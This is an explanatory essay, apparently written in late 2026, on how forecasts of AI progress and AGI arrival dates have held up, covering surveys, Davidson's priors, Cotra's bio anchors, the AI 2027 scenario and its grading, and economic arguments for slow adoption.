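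Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, did no better. He put the chance of a solution to a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. He had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas.

### Who was least wrong?

Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself with about 18 months of actual AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while experts had underestimated it somewhat less. The table shows some of the forecasts he checked, with the LEAP experts' median for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics.

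| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, median expert | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks with AI assistance, most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
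| Effect on GDP and employment, most forecasters | Not large by now | Not large so far |

Todd blames his errors partly on a mistake about growth rates. He had treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test as a gain of two points, when it was also a doubling. Four more gains of two points would bring the score to 12 percent, while four more doublings would bring it to 64 percent. He had also been unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends.

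Some short-range forecasts of AI progress have been accurate, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a math benchmark, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The forecasts were also close on a test of AI research and fairly close on two other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. An underestimated growth rate has much less time to compound in a one-year forecast than in a longer one.

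Company leaders did best in Todd's comparison. He found them slightly too optimistic, and suggests that treating their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked well. This rule is much less helpful for longer forecasts. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends four years later. Stretching those four years in the same proportion gives a date between 2029 and 2037.

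The leaders also disagreed with one another, so their forecasts have to be judged separately. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years. Only Musk's date has passed, and his wording makes it debatable whether he was right. All three know about unreleased systems, which helps their short-term forecasts, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

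People who expect AGI soon and people who dismiss it both tend to be too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website to answer questions about AI with ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them, so he could tell that the group was overconfident before anyone knew the answer. He found overconfidence both among readers who expected AGI soon and among those who dismissed it.

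Forecasts of AI's wider effects have held up better than forecasts of its abilities. An earlier analysis by Open Philanthropy found a similar split on the forecasting website Metaculus, where people had underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd and most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on GDP and employment by now. It may have had smaller effects, as Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that employers have cut entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI, though overall effects on employment were still small when they wrote.

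These economic forecasts deserve less credit than they might seem to, because GDP and employment usually change slowly. Predicting little change over 18 months is the same simple rule that individual forecasters failed to beat in the 2022 tournament. The rule fails when something changes quickly, as AI's test scores did. Its success so far is to be expected whether AI never has a large effect or has one only after a delay, as factory motors did.

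Longer-range forecasts will separate these possibilities better. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2 percent by 2030, while the existing trend implied 6.8 percent. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Official statistics will show how accurate the panel was, but they cannot prove Amodei wrong, because he said only that this could happen.

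## How are arrival dates for powerful AI worked out, and how have they held up?

Survey answers about AI rarely include the reasoning behind them, so when a date turns out wrong, nobody can tell which assumption caused the error. Some researchers therefore build explicit models, which may start from how long people have been trying to build AGI, how much computing power it might need, or how fast AI is improving. The AGI dates are still untested, but many of the numbers behind them have already been tested, and a few were badly wrong.

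### Starting from ignorance

Suppose a forecaster knows only that people have tried to do something for *n* years and failed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. It assumes that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, and that before anyone has tried, every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Each failed year makes the high values less plausible. After *n* failures, the chance of no success in the next *m* years is

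(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

The field of AI is usually said to have begun at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes 70 years without AGI by 2026. The median person alive today can expect to live another 47 years. The chance of continued failure over that period is 71/118, or 60 percent, which leaves a 40 percent chance of AGI.

The same rule gives absurd answers for a new field. With *n* = 0 and *m* = 1 it gives 1/2, so someone using it in 1956 would have expected AGI within a year with 50 percent probability. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy dealt with this problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He kept Laplace's approach but chose a much lower chance of success for the first year, based partly on how other ambitious research goals have fared. If that first chance is 1/*k*, the formula becomes

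(*n* + *k* − 1)/(*n* + *m* + *k* − 1)

Setting *k* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. The table shows the chance of AGI within 47 years of 2026 for three possible start dates, with Laplace's first-year chance and with a first-year chance of 1 in 300.

| Start of the count | Laplace's rule | First-year chance of 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1837, when Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer | 20% | 9% |
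| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 40% | 11% |
| 2012, when the methods behind today's AI began to win image-recognition contests | 76% | 13% |

Under Laplace's rule, the choice of start date changes the estimate almost fourfold. With the lower first-year chance, the start date hardly matters, but the estimate then depends on what that first-year chance is guessed to be. Counting from 1956, a first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives an estimate of 22 percent, while 1 in 1,000 gives 4 percent.

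Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes Davidson's framework as a series of trials, each of which succeeds or fails. Besides counting each calendar year as a trial, Davidson tried counting researchers' working years and the computing power used to develop AI. Both have grown quickly, so a recent year contains many more trials than a year in the 1960s, which raises the chance of an early arrival. His central estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible assumptions giving 1 to 18 percent. By 2100, his estimate was 20 percent, with a range of 5 to 35 percent.

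One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method useless because AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. That seems too harsh, since any estimate from past cases needs a starting point, and Davidson published the results of choosing different ones. A more serious limitation is that the method counts only failures to build AGI, so a year of rapid progress in AI lowers the forecast like any other year without AGI. The method is a reasonable place to start for someone who then takes other evidence into account.

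### Starting from computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. The most advanced AI of 2020, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ calculations to train. Nobody knew how many more a transformative system would need, so Cotra made several estimates from biology, which she called anchors. Some were based on a system that computes about as much as a human brain, with different lengths for the tasks it would have to learn. The most extreme was the number of calculations in all animals' brains over the whole of evolution. She weighted the anchors and combined them into a forecast, which the writer Scott Alexander reviewed in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

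She then forecast how fast developers would close the gap, based on the price of computing, how much companies would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Together these determine the growth of "effective compute", computing power adjusted for how efficiently programmers use it. Her median date was around 2050.

Alexander thinks Cotra's premises have held up very well. AI improved mainly because companies built bigger data centers, and her estimates of spending and prices were close. Even the strangest anchors distorted the forecast little, because the high and low ones roughly canceled out. But she and Davidson, who published an extended version of her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

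By a rough calculation, the choice of growth rate moves the arrival date by about ten years. Alexander puts the gap to be crossed at about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant yearly growth factor *g*, crossing it takes 12/log₁₀(*g*) years, which is almost 22 years if *g* is 3.6 and less than 12 if *g* is 10.7. Starting from 2020, the gap would close in about 2042 or 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because growth slows in later decades in her model.

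Most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent. Her main source was a study of programs that recognize images. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70 percent a year. She lowered that figure because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined task than on a broad one. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Her adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction, though even the study's figure would have been far too low.

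Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Alexander credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with seeing that such a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for important quantities instead of ranges. Under the model, dates as early as the median forecast of 2026 had less than a 10 percent chance.

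In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates from Epoch AI into Davidson's version of the model, which moved its AGI date from 2043 to 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging, because correcting one or two numbers would have produced an impressive forecast. But 2030 has not arrived, so the corrected date so far only matches what many other people believe. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggests instead that social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked respectable again. Nobody can rule this out, because forecasters see the answer while choosing the inputs.

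The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole method. He expected AI to arrive before 2050 because existing techniques would succeed quickly or, if they didn't, researchers would find better ones. No new approach of the kind he had in mind has appeared, but existing techniques have improved fast enough to make his broader claim look right. His forecast has held up better than Cotra's, although it was less detailed and gave planners no specific date.

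### Starting from measured progress

A newer kind of model starts from AI's current performance. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published one in April 2025 alongside the scenario AI 2027. In the model's simpler version, the forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a "superhuman coder". They gave about a 40 percent probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

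In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected to this curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a nanosecond. The forecasters could reply that they used the curve only for a limited period, but titotal also showed how little the data supported it. He fitted two different accelerating curves closely to METR's 11 data points, and by 2030 the horizon was infinite on one and a few months on the other.

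He also ran the model backward. It implied that AI research had gone at about 0.6 times its normal 2024 speed in 2022 and 1.1 times in 2025. Yet one of the forecasters believed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent over that period. Another problem was that a widely shared graph of the "AI 2027 prediction" had not come from the model. The forecasters accepted that the graph was unrepresentative and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve, but defended the project as a whole. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* compares the project to a military wargame, which can prepare people for a war even though it can't predict one precisely.

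In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model starts with an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it for programming. AI then gradually acquires "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, replaces the researchers whose judgment is worse than its own, and goes on to do the research that improves AI.

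The model's central assumption about this feedback is an equation for software efficiency, *S*:

growth rate of *S* = *E*/*S*^*β*

*E* is research effort, which combines the number of experiments with the taste of whoever chooses them. *β* measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. If *β* is 1 and effort stays constant, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling improves AI's research ability enough to more than double effort. The model can produce anything from a gradual slowdown to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, depending on two quantities that nobody can yet measure well.

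Its dates were also very sensitive to the time horizon. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing only how quickly successive doublings of the horizon become easier could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model leaves out the time horizon and does not treat coding and research taste as separate skills. It predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032.

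The forecasters came to share some of this worry. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They prefer to measure "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so their simplest method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

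The date changes considerably if only the starting value changes.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff | Autumn 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic's staff may well have overestimated how much their own product helped them. The two sources differ by two and a half years, and the difference is about the present, which should be easier to assess than the future.

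Lifland and colleagues also tried anchoring the model to AI companies' revenue, and were encouraged that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but weaker than if three separate teams had reached it, because the same forecasters chose the settings for all three methods and used the same model of what happens next.

### Two stories written in advance

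Unlike a model, which gives a spread of dates, a scenario describes one path in detail. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the story a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. It also lists some errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI to play the board game Diplomacy at a high human level in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

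Alexander wrote this while helping Kokotajlo with the sequel, so he was not a neutral judge, and nobody seems to have scored the whole story under fixed rules. The chip controls and the Diplomacy result both came too early to pass the 30 percent rule that Fye and colleagues used. They fit the older pattern in which people foresee what will happen better than when. Kokotajlo also stopped the story at 2026 and did not publish the promised continuation at the time, so his good record covers the years before the upheaval he expected.

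AI 2027, released in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI agents improve gradually until early 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. They pass human level in the middle of that year and reach superintelligence around the end of it. China steals the leading American system, an arms race follows, and the story then splits into two endings. AI 2027 gives numbers for many of the steps, including test scores, company revenues and the growth of computing power.

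In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened. For each measure, they calculated the pace of progress relative to the prediction. For example, if the scenario allowed 12 months for something that took 18, progress was at 67 percent of the predicted pace. They estimated the overall pace at about 65 percent of what the scenario predicted.

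| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how the results are combined. Averaging within categories first, as the authors preferred, gave 58 to 66 percent. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. Some individual measures were also ambiguous. METR's 80 percent time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the authors' published graph, which contained an error. By July, with more data, they thought the overall pace was nearer 75 percent, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

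They judged that most of the story's descriptive claims were on schedule. For example, AI assistants that could order a meal did appear in 2025, and few people used them. Such claims are easier to satisfy than a prediction of a specific test score. The forecasters were also grading their own work, though they published a spreadsheet that lets others check the numerical grades.

The grades also cover only the least controversial part of the story. Many people who thought superintelligence in 2027 was absurd could have accepted that AI companies' revenue would grow quickly in 2025. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the story's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly by then, so they also calculated a later period, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Both calculations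 assume that the leap will happen once its preconditions are in place, which skeptics doubt.

### How the authors' dates moved

In April 2025, neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. In the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the timing in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published. Most of the team still considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, or close to the most likely.

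The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the other 55 percent thinly over later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI will have arrived by the end of 2029 is 45 percent, so the median falls after 2029.

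AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs both men's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
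| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's first forecasts put AGI further away partly because he suspected that people drawn to AI safety were biased toward expecting it soon, and he corrected for that. Fast progress on AI tests then led him to move his date 29 years earlier over four years. Kokotajlo's median has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 since 2021, so his date has been getting closer, unlike those of forecasters who always put AI about 20 years away. If AGI does not arrive, he will be clearly wrong fairly soon.

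The dates moved later in January 2026 after the new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before it could fully automate coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. By August their medians were November 2027 and January 2030.

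On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather have no human researchers than have the world's best ones without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

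They calculated that AI had already sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, five months earlier than in AI 2027. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4 percent. The model's forecast was therefore wrong on the same quantity they had revised downward a year earlier.

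To get new dates, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and found a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The date moved somewhat later when they also required a match with a smaller speedup in May. This is a standard way to update a model, but a weak one when so few of its runs resemble what happened. If few runs matched because the model's equations are wrong, the surviving runs are wrong too. The forecasters looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no firm conclusion. They also extended several trends directly, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Those estimates are not independent either, since most depend on METR's report or on what Anthropic and its staff have reported about themselves.

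Outsiders found METR's evidence hard to judge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary. OpenAI soon published richer data about its own research and found, on a similar measure, only a small increase in the pace of progress. The two companies may really differ, but a forecast that moves by about three years because of one estimate, as Lifland's did, should move back somewhat if a second laboratory doesn't show the same effect.

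Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the authors had revised their forecast in the right direction but too far, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thought they should have revised it months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration all along. Waiting for outside evidence was reasonable, since both companies benefit when people believe their AI is improving quickly, but it made the revision more abrupt.

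Most of these shifts are small for someone asking about their own lifetime, because every median since 2022 falls well within the 47 years that the median person has left. The less likely dates matter more to that person. In August 2026 Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, but he gave a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive before October 2070, even if companies went as fast as they could. Headlines about his forecasts moving by two or three years left out that 10 percent chance.

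### What the detail was worth

Ten months was too short to find an error in Davidson's 8 percent, because another year without AGI barely changes it. Cotra's forecast had checkable inputs, but Crox didn't compare them with measured data until five years after its publication. Within a year of publishing AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland could say that events were moving more slowly than in the scenario, and on which measures. Publishing the code also helped, because titotal found faults in it that the authors then corrected.

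Early grades can mislead as well. In February 2026 the pace of 65 percent seemed to confirm that the story was too fast, but nine months later the forecasters thought real progress was ahead of the story on the measure they cared about most. The scores for 2025 were accurate but gave little indication of whether AI would speed up research in 2026. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating such forecasts as scenarios to plan around rather than as single dates, much as defense planners prepare for wars they consider unlikely.

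Many readers took the story's date for a prediction anyway. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group had revised its "doom timeline", and compared the scenario's 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. The group objected that 2027 was its old most likely year, while 2034 came from a new model using Lifland's settings, which were more cautious than Kokotajlo's. The complaint was fair, but the group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians prominently. Its medians had also moved two to four years later, so there was a real delay to report, though a smaller one.

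In April 2026, Observer was still calling 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment", although AI 2027's authors had spent months explaining that it was not. The year in the title probably shaped what people remembered more than the caveats about uncertainty did. Their November update was subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but its text still gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would not arrive by the end of 2027.

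## What are the reasons to expect no upheaval in our lifetimes?

The best reasons to doubt an upheaval concern how slowly people adopt technology. Claims that AI will never do original work have been harder to defend since it solved famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. But most arguments about slow adoption cover only the next ten or twenty years, and the median person alive today has about 47 years left.

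### Promises that failed

Several earlier predictions of technological upheaval did not come true. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion power within two decades, but no power station runs on fusion today. Two earlier AI booms ended, in the 1970s and around 1990, after programs that handled small demonstration problems failed on realistic ones and funders withdrew. According to Deccan Herald's *AI adoption*, promoters expected radio to bring "perpetual peace on earth" and television to end war.

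These promises failed for different reasons. Fusion and early AI did not work well enough. Concorde worked, but few passengers would pay for it. Radio and television worked and sold in huge numbers, but they did not end war. The recent results in mathematics weaken the comparison with earlier AI booms, because the Riemann hypothesis is not a demonstration problem, but they don't weaken the comparison with Concorde or television, whose engineers also delivered a working product.

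A list of famous failures is weak evidence of how often promises fail, because people remember the embarrassing failures. Skeptics have made bad forecasts too. In 2005 Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent. Fisher and Severini put the current American figure at about 92 percent and rising, though they add that Modis did not mean his number as a strict scientific prediction.

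### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argued that the great inventions of the century after 1870 could happen only once. Running water, for example, ended the chore of carrying water into the home, which no later invention can do again. He thought computers had changed daily life much less than electricity, plumbing and the car.

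*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, gives a reason to expect slower progress. It found that research productivity, the amount of progress a given amount of research produces, was falling in computer chips, farming and medicine. Fisher and Severini report that it may be halving about every 13 years across the economy. At that rate, research effort would have to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. Over the median person's remaining 47 years, it would have to grow about twelvefold (2^(47/13)), which is hard to imagine if only humans do the research.

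However, slow growth is a poor guide to what comes next. Productivity in American factories grew slowly for three decades before electric motors brought the surge of the 1920s. Gordon's argument also covers only inventions like those already made. A technology that did most people's jobs, or greatly slowed aging, would change daily life in a way no earlier invention has.

AI might also supply the missing research effort. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, distinguish innovations whose effect on growth fades once everyone has them from "inventions in the method of invention", whose effect lasts. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, describe a related result by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In a standard growth model, faster automation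 of research has the same effect as faster population growth, because both add researchers.

The proofs of 2026 are good evidence that AI can do this in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Evidence from other research is less encouraging. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report asking leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The slowdown argument is weaker than in 2020, but much of science still depends on judgment and slow experiments.

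### How fast can people adopt AI?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades even if its abilities keep improving quickly. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies build products from it. Individuals then learn to use the products, and organizations, professions and laws change to suit them. Each step takes time, and a better model speeds up only some of them.

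Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view, because they never expected AI's abilities to stall. The proofs therefore don't undermine their argument. They argue that AI that improves itself wouldn't undermine it either, because many of the limits lie outside the AI. Even with a better-designed AI, people would still have to wait for clinical trials, court rulings and customers' decisions.

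New technology can be slow to spread. Air traffic controllers still depend on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite its obvious drawbacks. In 2024, about 12 percent of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan notes that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. He estimates that this raises labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people are about 25 percent more productive while using it.

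The same arithmetic suggests modest effects for some years. If AI assisted with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, as the median LEAP expert expected, and made those hours 25 percent more productive, total productivity would be 4.5 percent higher than without AI. That would be valuable, but spread over several years it would hardly be an industrial revolution. The effect would be larger if AI made each assisted hour much more productive, as it might if it could complete whole projects.

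One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also suggests that some barriers can fall quickly. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users tried them on any given day. Then the company introduced a system that chose the model automatically, and they acknowledge that use rose dramatically. The better product made the choice for users, so adoption didn't have to wait decades for their habits to change. Other barriers, such as a hospital's legal duties, are harder to change.

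The word "normal" can mislead readers about how much change to expect. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, although its effects were arguably society-shaking. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that Narayanan expects AI to automate growing portions of human occupations, yet compares this with the internet, which did not automate occupations in that way. The objection is good if "normal" describes the size of the change, but it is weaker against what Narayanan and Kapoor say about speed.

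Kapoor and colleagues state more explicitly that AI is transformative, that they expect it to keep improving quickly, and that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They also want to remove some of the obstacles. For instance, they ask how regulators could speed up clinical trials, which still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery. If such reforms succeed, AI's effects will arrive sooner than we would expect from past technologies.

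Upheaval could also be delayed by decades and still come in our lifetimes. The main effects of factory motors came 40 years after their first use. If AI's main effects took as long, counting from 2026, they would arrive in 2066. The median person alive today can expect to see that year, though most people now over 50 can't. So the normal-technology view is a strong argument against upheaval by 2030 but a weak one against upheaval by 2073.

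### When some tasks resist automation

Economists have a more mathematical reason to expect limited effects. Suppose the economy needs many tasks in fixed proportions, and AI takes over a share *s* of the work at no cost. Workers move to the remaining tasks, and output per hour rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. Automating half the work doubles output, and automating 90 percent raises it tenfold. However fast the AI becomes, output can't rise further until AI takes over more tasks.

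Aghion, Jones and Jones found that bottlenecks can prevent an explosion of growth in the long run. Fisher and Severini describe a version of this problem between industries, where slow progress in one holds back all those that depend on it. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power's gains came only after 1830 because the industries that used it were at first too small to raise overall productivity much.

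In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu applied similar reasoning to AI and estimated that it would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks he expected companies to find profitable to automate in that time, less than 5 percent, by the average cost savings on each, about 15 percent.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same kind of calculation but reaches about 20 percent over ten years. It multiplies the share of tasks AI could affect (19.9 percent), the expected gain in productivity on those tasks (175.1 percent) and labor's share of costs (57 percent). The result seems too high, because a worker who becomes 175 percent more productive finishes a task in 36 percent of the time, which saves 64 percent of the labor cost. Replacing 175.1 percent with 64 percent gives about 7 percent. That is still ten times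 Acemoglu's figure, mostly because the calculation assumes that employers will use AI wherever it could help.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that forecasts of AI's economic effect range from a few percent of GDP over a decade to explosive growth, largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. The low estimates assume that AGI won't arrive, so they can't be evidence against it. Acemoglu's figure also covers only ten years, and he was skeptical of forecasting further ahead.

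Surveys show the same split. Chow and colleagues cite one in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist after 2070, although the answers varied with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of European economists, 64 percent expected AI to raise world growth to between 4 and 6 percent a year over the next decade, and 36 percent expected no change. Many of the 64 percent commented that they actually expected a smaller increase. The surveys are from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how economists reacted to the AI of 2026.

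Bottlenecks are a better argument against explosive growth than against upheaval. If AI took over half of all work within 20 years, the formula would give extra growth of only about 3.5 percent a year. That is far short of explosive growth of 30 percent, but half of what people do at work would still have changed within a generation. The argument also fails completely if AI and robots can eventually do every task. The results in mathematics make that somewhat easier to believe for intellectual work, but they don't show that machines could do jobs like nursing or plumbing.

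### What the economy showed in late 2026

In early 2026, the economic data showed little sign of an upheaval. Deccan Herald reported on a large survey in which 80 percent of firms saw no effect of AI on their productivity or employment. The share of employees who told Gallup that their workplace had adopted AI had leveled off at 38 percent. Even Sam Altman of OpenAI called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow". *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* discusses an essay by the writer Derek Thompson, who pointed out that growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

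The figures from late 2026 are harder to interpret. Axios reported in November that the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, partly because companies were investing so much in AI. But building a data center adds to GDP whether or not anyone later makes good use of it. Output per hour is a better measure of whether AI is helping people work, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it had risen by 2.1 percent in a year, near the low end of the annual growth rates of the previous two years.

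White-collar employment is harder for skeptics to explain. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated in November that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicted. The number of white-collar jobs had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, so it would be easy to miss in news reports.

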